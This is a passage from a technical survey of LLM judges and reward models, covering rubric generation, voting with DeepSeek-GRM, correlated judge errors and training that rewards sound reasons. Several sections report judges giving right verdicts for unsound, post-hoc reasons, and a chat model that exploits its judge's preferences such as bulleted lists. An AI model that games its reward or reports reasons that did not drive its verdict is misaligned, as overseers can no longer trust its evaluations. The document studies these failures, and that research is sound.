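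RRD did not close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description because no code was available. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 57.6%, slightly less than the same judge scored with rubrics it wrote itself. A rival group's reconstruction may have missed something important, and this one used a different weak model from the original to filter rubric items. The method also took a lot of computation. For each pair of responses, it generated eight sample answers and checked rubric items against them about 240 times before judging the pair.

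### Comparing rubrics by the responses they reward

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) looks for weak rubric items without collecting preference data. Starting from a single request, a model proposes changes to a rubric over several rounds. The system chooses between the old and new versions by writing pairs of responses that differ in whether they satisfy the criteria, then comparing those responses instead of the rubrics' wording. One comparison checks whether a strong response that breaks a proposed criterion improves when it is changed to meet that criterion.

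In the savings example, the system could take a response that asks for the interest rate and add a figure calculated from an invented rate. If the new response is no better, "gives a numerical result" is a bad criterion. The check still depends on a model to determine whether the response has improved, and a judge that favors confident figures would keep the criterion.

The full method averaged 79.24% over nine evaluation sets. The average fell to 73.41% with only one round of revision, to 74.28% when the method compared the texts of the rubrics instead of responses, and to 76.11% without the test on strong responses. These figures support testing what a criterion does before relying on it, since a criterion can sound reasonable and still reward a worse response. But they compare versions of one method, so they don't measure how close its rubrics come to those of experts.

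### Consistency with a model's own criteria

Even a poor rubric might be useful if the model that wrote it applied it consistently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for evaluating chatbot responses (HelpSteer2), open-ended dialogue (USR), news summaries (SummEval) and summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed). Each model then scored texts with its own criteria and with the human-written criteria from the dataset.

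These criteria apply to a whole task, whereas each RubricBench rubric applies to one instruction. A model typically wrote five to eight criteria, such as coherence or relevance. Depending on the model and the prompt, 59% to 94% of the distinct criteria corresponded to a human-written one, a much closer match than in RubricBench. General qualities are easier to guess than a request's particular requirements, and a broad heading such as "coherence" is also easier to match.

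Siro and colleagues measured consistency by having each model score the same texts with and without worked examples in the prompt, then correlating the two sets of scores. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column shows how well the models' scores matched human scores when the models used the human-written criteria without examples.

| Task | Consistency, own criteria | Consistency, human criteria | Correlation with human scores |
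|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Dialogue | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

In these averages, the models were more consistent with their own criteria than with human ones only on news summaries, and were much less consistent with their own on dialogue. Siro and colleagues conclude that models understand their own criteria better than human ones, but the averages don't support that as a general claim.

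Consistency is also a weak sign of accuracy. When the models scored chatbot responses under the human criteria, their repeated scores agreed fairly closely with each other (0.81) but only moderately with the human scores (0.48). *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade written legal answers, warns that a bad rubric can make every grade consistent but wrong. It recommends that an expert review any rubric drafted by a model.

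Siro and colleagues also tested whether other models apply the same criteria in the same way. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For dialogue, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, no criterion from either model exceeded 0.20, and Llama's "accuracy" reached only 0.07. Judges that can't verify the medical facts will score "accuracy" differently from one another, even though the word looks clear in a rubric.

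## Sampling many sets of criteria and combining the verdicts

A judge that writes its own criteria may write different ones each time it sees the same responses, and may then reach a different verdict. Voting uses this variation by sampling several evaluations of the same responses and adding up or counting their verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed DeepSeek-GRM, the judge trained with self-principled critique tuning, with voting in mind. They suggest that each principle represents one perspective on a response, so many sets of principles give a more accurate picture than one.

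### Adding the scores

For each vote, DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses in a newly shuffled order, writes new principles and a critique, and scores each response from 1 to 10. A program then adds up the scores. If S_{i,j} is the score of response i in sample j, the final score after k samples is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose a judge scores two responses in three samples, giving them 7 and 6, then 5 and 6, then 8 and 6. The totals are 20 and 18, so the first response wins even though it scored lower in the second sample.

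Adding scores can pick a different winner from counting wins. If the samples had given 6 and 5, 6 and 5, and 2 and 9, the first response would have won two samples out of three but lost on the totals, by 14 to 19. Adding scores is sensible if the judge gives large margins only when it has found a serious fault. But the reward in DeepSeek-GRM's training does not depend on the size of the margin, so training does not directly reward margins that reflect how serious a fault is.

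Totals also break ties. A judge that scores in whole numbers will often give two decent responses the same score, and the evaluation picks one of them at random. The total of eight votes can range from 8 to 80, which makes exact ties much rarer. Shuffling the order of the responses also offsets position bias, because a judge that favours whichever response comes first will favour each one in about half of the samples.

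Liu, Wang and colleagues publish one vote in full. A user asked for a JavaScript function that computes a number sequence, and only the second response had the right formula. The three samples scored the two responses 8 and 8, 5 and 9, and 7 and 10, for totals of 20 and 27. The first sample's critique wrongly reported a mistake in the correct formula. All three sets of principles gave correctness a weight of 40%, and the last two had the same four headings and weights. The vote made up for the bad critique, and differences between the principles contributed little to that correction.

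### Filtering the samples with a meta reward model

Some sampled judgments are worse than others, but adding up their scores counts them all equally. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate scalar reward model, called the meta reward model, to rate the judgments. Its input is the conversation, the responses, and the judge's principles and critique. It was trained on judgments by DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-GRM, each labeled by whether the right response got the highest score.

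The vote then includes only the judgments with the highest meta scores, by default the top half. In the JavaScript example, the meta scores were −15.8, 1.3 and 1.7. Keeping the best two would remove the judgment with the faulty critique and leave totals of 12 and 19.

### Results with up to 32 votes

The table gives DeepSeek-GRM-27B's results on the four benchmarks that Liu, Wang and colleagues used. In the greedy run, the judge always chooses the most probable next token. The other rows use random sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

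| Method | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One random sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 votes, filtered | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

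Liu, Wang and colleagues compare voting with a single random sample and report a gain of 3.1 points for 32 votes, or 4.9 with the meta reward model. But a single random sample scores two points lower than a greedy run, so about two thirds of the 3.1 points only recovers that loss. Compared with the greedy run, eight votes add 0.7 points and 32 votes add 1.1. RewardBench accounts for most of this improvement, and the gains on human preferences and correctness are 0.6 points each.

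The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with other judges. DeepSeek-GRM gains 2.7 points from one random sample to eight votes, and the version without reinforcement learning gains 1.5, which suggests that reinforcement learning makes voting more useful. With a greedy run as the baseline, the gains are closer, at 0.7 and 0.5. The plain judge from the same experiments goes from 67.8 with a greedy run to 67.6 with eight votes. This judge names a winner instead of giving scores, but its prompt also asks for criteria specific to the request, so writing new criteria for every sample is evidently not enough to make voting helpful.

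Voting helped more when the judge scored one response at a time. On ReaLMistake, which tests whether judges can find errors in single responses, eight votes raised the probability of scoring a sound response above a flawed one from 72.2% to 74.4%. Adding up the scores gives a finer scale than a single whole number from 1 to 10, which is useful when there is no second response to compare.

Filtering with the meta reward model helped more than adding votes did. Eight filtered votes scored a point higher than 32 unfiltered ones. But the filter may not work by identifying good principles. The meta reward model also takes the responses as input, so it may partly be identifying the better response and favouring judgments that agree, whatever their principles. When Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only the top-rated judgment out of 32, accuracy on PPE correctness was 65.2%, two points higher than with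 the best 16, while the RMB score fell from 70.3 to 65.2. Their ordinary scalar reward model differs from the best-16 vote in the same way, with 66.7 on correctness and 57.9 on RMB. Adding an ordinary scalar model's scores to the unfiltered votes would show how much of the gain comes from identifying the better response.

### What the principles contribute

If voting works by combining perspectives, a judge that writes no principles should gain less from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested such a version with a greedy run and with eight votes:

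| Version | One greedy run | 8 votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With principles | 69.9 | 70.6 | 0.7 |
| Without principles | 67.5 | 68.0 | 0.5 |

Principles raise the score by about 2.5 points in both columns, but they change the gain from voting by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The judge without principles still writes a different critique in each sample, and this variation seems to be enough to produce most of the gain. Liu, Wang and colleagues call principles crucial both for a single run and for voting. The figures support this for accuracy, but hardly at all for the gain from voting. The comparison stops at eight votes, so it doesn't show whether principles matter more at 32.

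Liu, Wang and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the judge had usually written suitable principles but applied them badly, for example because it miscounted or lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes it gave the principles the wrong weights. If most errors arise in the critique, sampling new principles will often not correct them.

Better principles help within a single judgment, even when another model wrote them. GPT-4o's own principles had not helped it on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, but principles written by DeepSeek-GRM raised its score from 76.1% to 78.1%, or about nine more pairs judged correctly.

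### More rubrics and more refinement on RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from sampling more rubrics on RubricBench, whose pairs they had selected to mislead judges. They varied the number of rubrics that a model wrote for each instruction, the number of times it revised a rubric, and the number of human-written items it received:

| What increased | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
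|---|---|---|
| Self-written rubrics, from 4 to 32 | 48.0% → 46.8% | roughly level, 56.7% to 57.5% |
| Steps of refinement | 46.7% → 46.4% → 45.7% | 58.0% → 58.6% → 58.2% |
| Human-written items, from 2 to 8 | 64.5% → 72.7% | 75.4% → 85.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps only when the rubric is sound. But the last row can't be fairly compared with the first. Human-written items complete one good rubric, since each covers a requirement the others omit. A newly sampled rubric comes from the same model as the others and is likely to have the same gaps. In the savings example, most of a model's 32 rubrics would probably require a calculation even though the interest rate is missing.

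Refinement has a similar weakness. The model revises its rubric without new information about what the user needs, so it can improve the wording and still omit the requirement to ask for the rate.

DeepSeek-GRM and RubricBench also tested different kinds of judge, since the RubricBench models had no training in writing criteria and wrote them without seeing the responses. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the judge applied each sampled rubric separately and took a vote, or merged the rubrics into one long list. A merged list could lower accuracy by burying the useful items.

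### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Even without these differences, voting could help on one benchmark and fail on another. It removes errors that vary between samples and keeps those that most samples share. Let p(x) be the probability that one sample gives the right verdict on case x. If p(x) is above one half, a majority of many samples will almost certainly be right, and if it is below one half, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Leaving aside cases where p(x) is exactly one half, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches

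$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \text{accuracy}(k) = \Pr\!\big(p(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.7 on 70% of the cases and with probability 0.3 on the rest. A single sample has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the majority is right 78.4% of the time on the first group and 21.6% of the time on the second, so the accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 \approx 0.61$$

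Nine samples bring it to about 0.66, and adding more can't take it above 0.70. As it approaches that limit, the judge is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. Summing scores works the same way, except that the outcome depends on whether the better response gets the higher score on average.

If the proportions are reversed, so that the judge is usually wrong on 70% of the cases, one sample has an accuracy of 0.42. Three samples lower it to about 0.39, and more samples lower it towards 0.30. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o-mini on RubricBench, if the experiment used voting. Its accuracy was below 50% from the start, and cases with p(x) below one half are probably common because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs.

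Voting also fails to help DeepSeek-GRM on some tasks. On the coding pairs in PPE, it scored 50.1% with a greedy run and 49.9% with 32 votes. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave it the correct answer or solution, its coding accuracy rose to 86.6%. Its accuracy over all the correctness pairs rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, whereas the 32 votes had added 0.6 points. Most of the errors on these pairs therefore came from missing information, such as whether a program works, which the judge lacks in every sample.

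### Votes from different models

Using several models instead of one should reduce shared errors, since developers train their models differently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels came from the majority of 100 human annotators.

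Kohli measured how much the models' errors overlapped and converted the result into an effective number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ̄, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13 ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

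The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model, at 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Standard methods of weighting the votes, even when given the correct labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The task is narrower than judging chatbot responses, but the panel's effective number of votes was also low on RewardBench pairs, at 2.0.

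*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, whose average error correlation of 0.21 made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger judges were not more independent. Frontier models had an average correlation of 0.56, even across companies, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones gave the highest accuracy of the combinations tested. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tested how well judges assess plausibility, all 11 judge configurations missed the same 5 of 30 difficult items.

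Samples from a single judge share the same training and gaps in knowledge, so their errors are probably at least as strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.6, eight votes would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and 32 votes to about 1.6. That would fit the small difference between 8 and 32 votes in DeepSeek-GRM's results. The 0.6 is only an illustration, since none of these experiments measures the correlation between samples of a judge that writes its own criteria.

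### Choosing varied criteria

A developer can also select criteria for their variety and put them all in one prompt, rather than relying on random samples to differ. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method also known as Auto-Rubric. For each labelled preference pair, a model writes criteria, checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred response, and revises them up to ten times if the judge does not. A program then selects about 60 criteria from the pool, and a model groups them under five headings. The judge uses the same rubric for every instruction. The procedure needed only 70 preference pairs.

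To measure variety, the program turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then calculates the coding rate of the set:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}\,E^\top E\right)$$

Here m is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their vectors, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. For one criterion whose vector has length 1, C is ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises it to ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. The program keeps adding the criterion that raises C most and stops when further criteria barely raise it.

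As the judge, Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2 with criteria selected this way, 79.1% with criteria picked at random from the pool, and 75.6% with no rubric. The advantage over random selection was smaller on RM-Bench, at 1.3 points. Variety seems to help, but checking each criterion against a labelled pair may have mattered as much, since even randomly picked criteria improved the judge's score. Selecting for variety also cannot add criteria that are missing from the pool. On RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.8% with Auto-Rubric and 56.4% without a rubric.

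*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a judge's free-form reasoning as a list of principles, each with its own judgment and preferred response. This makes several perspectives visible in one evaluation, but they all come from the same reasoning, so an early misreading can affect every item.

*C2* (2026) deals with bad criteria by discarding them. Its judge receives a sampled rubric and must label it helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. If it labels the rubric misleading, it evaluates the responses again without any rubric. Training rewards the judge for getting both the verdict and the label right. In the savings example, a judge that recognized the demand for a calculation as misleading could ignore it. By contrast, DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model keeps half of the judgments even if they all rely on the same bad principle. But after discarding a rubric,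 *C2*'s judge can do no better than it would without criteria.

### The cost of a verdict

Voting multiplies the amount of text a judge writes. Suppose one judgment takes 150 tokens for the principles and 350 for the critique. Eight votes then take 4,000 tokens and 32 votes take 16,000. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a judge can write about eight samples in parallel without much extra delay, but the computation still grows with the number of samples. For their judge, going from 8 to 32 votes quadrupled the computation and added 0.4 points. Filtering eight votes with the meta reward model added 1.4 points and required only eight extra runs of a model that outputs a single number.

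Reusing blind criteria, as Liu, Xu and colleagues can with the rubrics from OpenRubrics, saves tokens. At the token counts above, judging eight pairs with one stored rubric would take 150 + 8 × 350 = 2,950 tokens, compared with 4,000 with new criteria for each pair. However, any mistake in the stored rubric affects all eight verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM cannot reuse its principles this way without giving up the variation between samples or the access to the responses.

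*RewardVerse* (2026) reports that a video judge took about 1.7 seconds to score a video without a rubric and 2.0 seconds with one, an increase of about 18%. One rubric can be used for every video made from the same request. The relative increase would probably be larger for a text judge, since processing the video frames takes up much of the time with or without a rubric.

A developer could instead use the computation to run a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27B judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, and a 671B version scored 88.4% with one greedy run. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling can help as much as using a larger model. But they trained the larger judge on only 50,000 sampled judgments and without reinforcement learning, so it did not get the full benefit of their method.

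The smaller judge doesn't save computation in this comparison either. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base of the larger judge, the model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Thirty-two judgments by a 27B model therefore need roughly 23 times as much computation as one judgment of the same length by the larger model. However, the 27B judge needs only about one twenty-fifth of the memory.

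### Longer reasoning instead of more samples

The remaining alternative is to let the judge reason for longer in a single run. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes far more text per judgment than DeepSeek-GRM, on 300 examples from RewardBench:

| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one greedy run | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
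| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 95.5 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 filtered votes | 95.3 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one run | 97.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 84.9 |

R1 did best on reasoning, where it scored almost nine points higher than 32 unfiltered votes. Longer reasoning can correct a calculation that every short critique gets wrong, an error that voting would keep. R1 did much worse on safety and harder chat, perhaps because nobody had trained it to judge. In those categories, the judge often has to decide what a good response should do.

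The comparison is rough because R1 is a much larger model than DeepSeek-GRM-27B, and its average, based on 300 examples, is uncertain by about four points either way. Whitehouse and colleagues reported 90.6% for R1 on RewardBench, almost six points higher than that average. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's judgments became longer mainly on reasoning tasks, hardly changed in length for ordinary chat and became slightly shorter for safety.

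## Whether written criteria make a verdict easier to audit

More samples and longer reasoning may make verdicts more accurate, but people who rely on a verdict may also want to audit it by checking whether the reasons for it are sound. A scalar reward model gives them only a number, while a judge that writes criteria gives them those criteria and a separate verdict on each one before the final verdict.

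### Three premises

The written evaluation justifies the final verdict only if three premises are true:

1. The criteria are the right ones for the request.
2. Each local verdict is correct.
3. The final verdict follows from the local verdicts.

A verdict can be right even when one of these is false. In the restaurant example, the user wants only the name and the eatType, and Response B is better because Response A adds the location and price range. Each of these constructed evaluations picks B, but for a faulty reason:

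| Evaluation | Fault |
|---|---|
| The shorter response is better. B is shorter, so B wins. | Wrong criterion: it would also reward a response that left out the name. |
| The response must give both attributes. A leaves out the eatType, so B wins. | Wrong local verdict: A gives both. |
| The response must give only the requested attributes. A adds two and B adds none. B wins because its tone is more professional. | The verdict does not follow: tone is not among the criteria. |

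Ordinary accuracy counts all three as successes, and outcome-only training rewards them all.

Judges often reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning because a pairwise verdict has only two possible values. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' answers with their reasoning on mathematics problems and preference pairs. In mathematics, where there are many possible answers, invalid reasoning almost never led to the right one. On preference pairs, models frequently chose the right response but gave a flawed critique. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with wrong critiques.

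A simple model gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on a share s of the pairs and always gets those right, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, and the share of its right verdicts that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s+(1-s)/2}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

At an accuracy of 75%, s is 0.5, so a third of the right verdicts are guesses. At 90%, one in nine is.

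### Errors in applying a correct rubric

On RubricBench, even the most accurate judge got 14.7% of the pairs wrong when using human-written rubrics. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors partly to ambiguous preferences and partly to judges misapplying the rubric, and they give several examples of misapplication.

In the clearest case, a user needs to fix code that spaces out planets, and the rubric requires a complete replacement for one function. Response A supplies the whole function, while Response B offers only a patch and a separate alternative. The judge notes that B fails this requirement but chooses B anyway for its better explanation. Because the requirement was binding, the quality of the explanation should have counted only between responses that met it.

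Another rubric requires a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Response A is a screenplay about an invented quarterback. Response B names a real quarterback but puts him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge found that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose A because it met four of the five items. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit re-weighting, because the judge replaced the experts' priorities with a count of items met. But the published rubric states no priorities, so a reader could not tell from the rubric that counting was wrong.

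In a third case, both responses to a question about hydration met every rubric item. The judge chose one because it better fit "healthy hydration practices", a criterion the judge had added. The benchmark requires a winner, so the judge had to go beyond the rubric or guess.

An auditor could catch the planet error just by reading the evaluation, because the judge recorded the failed item. In the other two cases, the rubrics did not specify how to rank the items or break a tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard constraints from soft ones and stating the weights.

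A program can then combine the local verdicts, as in OpenRS, so that the final verdict is guaranteed to follow from them. But the weights also need checking. In the planet case, a weighted average could still favour B if the explanation had enough weight. A rule that rejects any incomplete replacement would prevent this.

The strictest rule is an all-must-pass checklist, which rejects a response if it fails any item. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) divides responsibility for a rejection among the checklist items using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If a response fails f items, each failed item gets 1/f of the responsibility and the passed items get none. When only one item failed, an auditor can concentrate on that finding because the rejection depends on it alone, but when four failed, overturning any one finding would leave the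 rejection in place.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

To find out whether judges have the right reasons, researchers need something to compare them with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used the explanations that human annotators wrote for their preferences in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points, and Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the examples with three to seven points. The judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict, and another model scores how well they match the human points. For one example, the result is

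$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}s_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of human points and s_ij is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the judge's reason j matches human point i. M is a set of matches that uses each point and each reason at most once. Without this limit, a vague remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could earn credit for several points.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips that include the idea of playing in advance and keep to a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred Response B and made four points: Response A leaves out the product name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the four points, including the one against B. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and the heading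 "Under 100 Characters", but did not check whether the advertisements were under 100 characters.

The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, though their verdicts were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its aims during training, and their data show only that the judge's reasons differ from people's.

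A low score does not always mean the reasons are bad. The human point about hashtags is debatable, since many advertisements use them, and a judge that does not criticize them loses a quarter of the available score. A judge that gives five reasons also cannot match all seven human points. The measure also does not penalize false reasons, so if two judges each match two human points and give three other reasons, they could score the same even if one judge's other reasons are true and the other's are invented.

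Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a yes-or-no test instead. They illustrate the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. Response A is sympathetic and Response B is clinical. The judge correctly chooses A, but because A has a bulleted list. They call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{\text{right verdicts with unsound reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

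To decide which reasons are unsound, Google's Gemini-3-Pro compares the judge's text with a reference explanation. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error, and checks whether the judge names them. The table shows some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
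| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RM-R1 32B, prompted for rubrics | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| RM-R1 32B, not prompted for rubrics | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RRM-32B, another reasoning judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |

All seven are within five points of each other on accuracy, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. Comparing the two versions of RM-R1 gives some of the best evidence that writing criteria improves a judge's reasons. The version prompted for rubrics also had less spurious correctness on RewardBench 2, by 7 points, and on PPE's human preferences, by 17 points. However, the two versions also differed in training, so the rubric may not be the cause.

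Gemini-3-Pro's own result deserves less trust because it also prepared the references and decided whether each judge agreed with them. On HelpSteer3, it compiled the references from human reviews. The other two benchmarks have only preference labels, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references after seeing which response had won. This is itself post-hoc rationalization, so a reference may give a plausible reason that was not the annotators' real one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference may have several valid reasons, but argue that strong models mostly agree with the references. That agreement could also come from tendencies that strong models share.

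### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Both groups also trained judges in two ways. One version earned a reward for every right verdict, and the other also needed suitable reasons. In the table, higher is better throughout, and the last two rows give the share of right verdicts with sound reasons:

| Measure | Before | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
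| Wang and colleagues, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge, HelpSteer3 | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge, HelpSteer3 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse in three of the four rows. But the 14B judge's verdict accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The 8B judge's reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3 but got slightly worse on the other two benchmarks.

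Wang and colleagues also found that, under outcome-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. One would expect such praise from a judge that picks a winner first and then defends it, though it could also be a shorter write-up of a real comparison. General claims that code had a logical error replaced specific evidence, such as the error's location. Checking the code takes more work than making such a claim but earns the same reward if the verdict is right.

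Both groups changed the reward so that a right verdict is not enough. Wang and colleagues multiply a reward for the verdict, 1 or 0, by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons:

$$R=\mathbf{1}(\text{right verdict})\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k$$

Here m_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points. If only the first and third reasons match, the reward for a right verdict is (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If only the third and fifth match, it is (1/3 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.18. The judge therefore earns a higher reward by putting the important reasons first.

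When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Good reasons therefore do not guarantee a verdict that follows from them, so the reward has to cover the verdict as well.

Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a model approves the reasons. They used GPT-OSS-120B to check the reasons during training because Gemini-3-Pro would have cost too much. Under both methods, a right verdict with no approved reasons earns the same reward as a wrong verdict. This discourages lucky guesses, but it also withholds the reward from a judge that gives a valid reason the reference doesn't include.

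The judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. Wang and colleagues' 14B judge scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, against 70.0% for the version trained only on outcomes, and a 30B judge gained 6.3 points. The judge may simply have learned more from the same pairs, because a human explanation gives it much more information about each pair than a label does. In creative writing, a field outside the training data, it improved only slightly on the untrained model. This suggests that part of the improvement on HelpSteer3 came from learning what those annotators tend to mention.

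The quality of the reasons also matters when a judge supplies rewards for training other models. Lai and colleagues trained one chat model with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B. The two judges have nearly the same verdict accuracy, but RRM-32B has much higher spurious correctness. The reward rose in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the other got much worse. One explanation is that a chat model learns to write bulleted lists if its judge rewards them, whether or not the lists help.

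Supervising the judges' reasons brought smaller but consistent gains. Over eight benchmarks, chat models trained with Lai and colleagues' 8B judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the outcome-only version. With the 14B judge, the average was 61.7, compared with 59.4. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the creative writing score rose from 62.0% to 69.1%, but the gain on difficult general prompts was within the margin of error.

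Lai and colleagues report that the share of verdicts with both the right answer and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the chat models' results, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. But the calculation seems to include only seven judges, and with so few, a single failure like RRM-32B's can strongly affect a correlation.

### STEP-GRM: supervising each local verdict

Matching a judge's reasons to human ones tests the first two premises together, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* tests them separately. Its judge, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric after reading both responses, marks each criterion as favouring A, B or neither, and then gives a verdict. The paper measures how well the criteria agree with those in human feedback from HelpSteer3 and, where a criterion matches, whether the judge marked it correctly.

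| Version | Verdict accuracy | Agreement with human criteria | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only training again improved the verdicts while making the criteria and local verdicts worse. STEP-GRM adds a remedy for each.

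The remedy for the criteria is a reference rubric that the judge sees only in training. The judge first writes an evaluation from its ordinary prompt q. The same model then calculates how probable each token of that evaluation would have been with a prompt q⁺ that also contains the reference rubric. If z_t is the token at position t, the gap between the two log-probabilities is

$$\Delta_t=\ln\pi_\theta(z_t\mid q^+,z_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(z_t\mid q,z_{<t})$$

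and the added loss is the average over all tokens of

$$g_t\,\Delta_t,\qquad g_t=\sigma(5\Delta_t)$$

The gate g_t sets how much each token counts. If the reference rubric raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, Δ_t is 0.69 and the gate is about 0.97. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the gate is about 0.03. With the gate and the probability under q⁺ held fixed, reducing the loss makes the judge more likely to write the tokens that the reference rubric supports and has almost no effect on the others. The judge can then write similar criteria without the reference.

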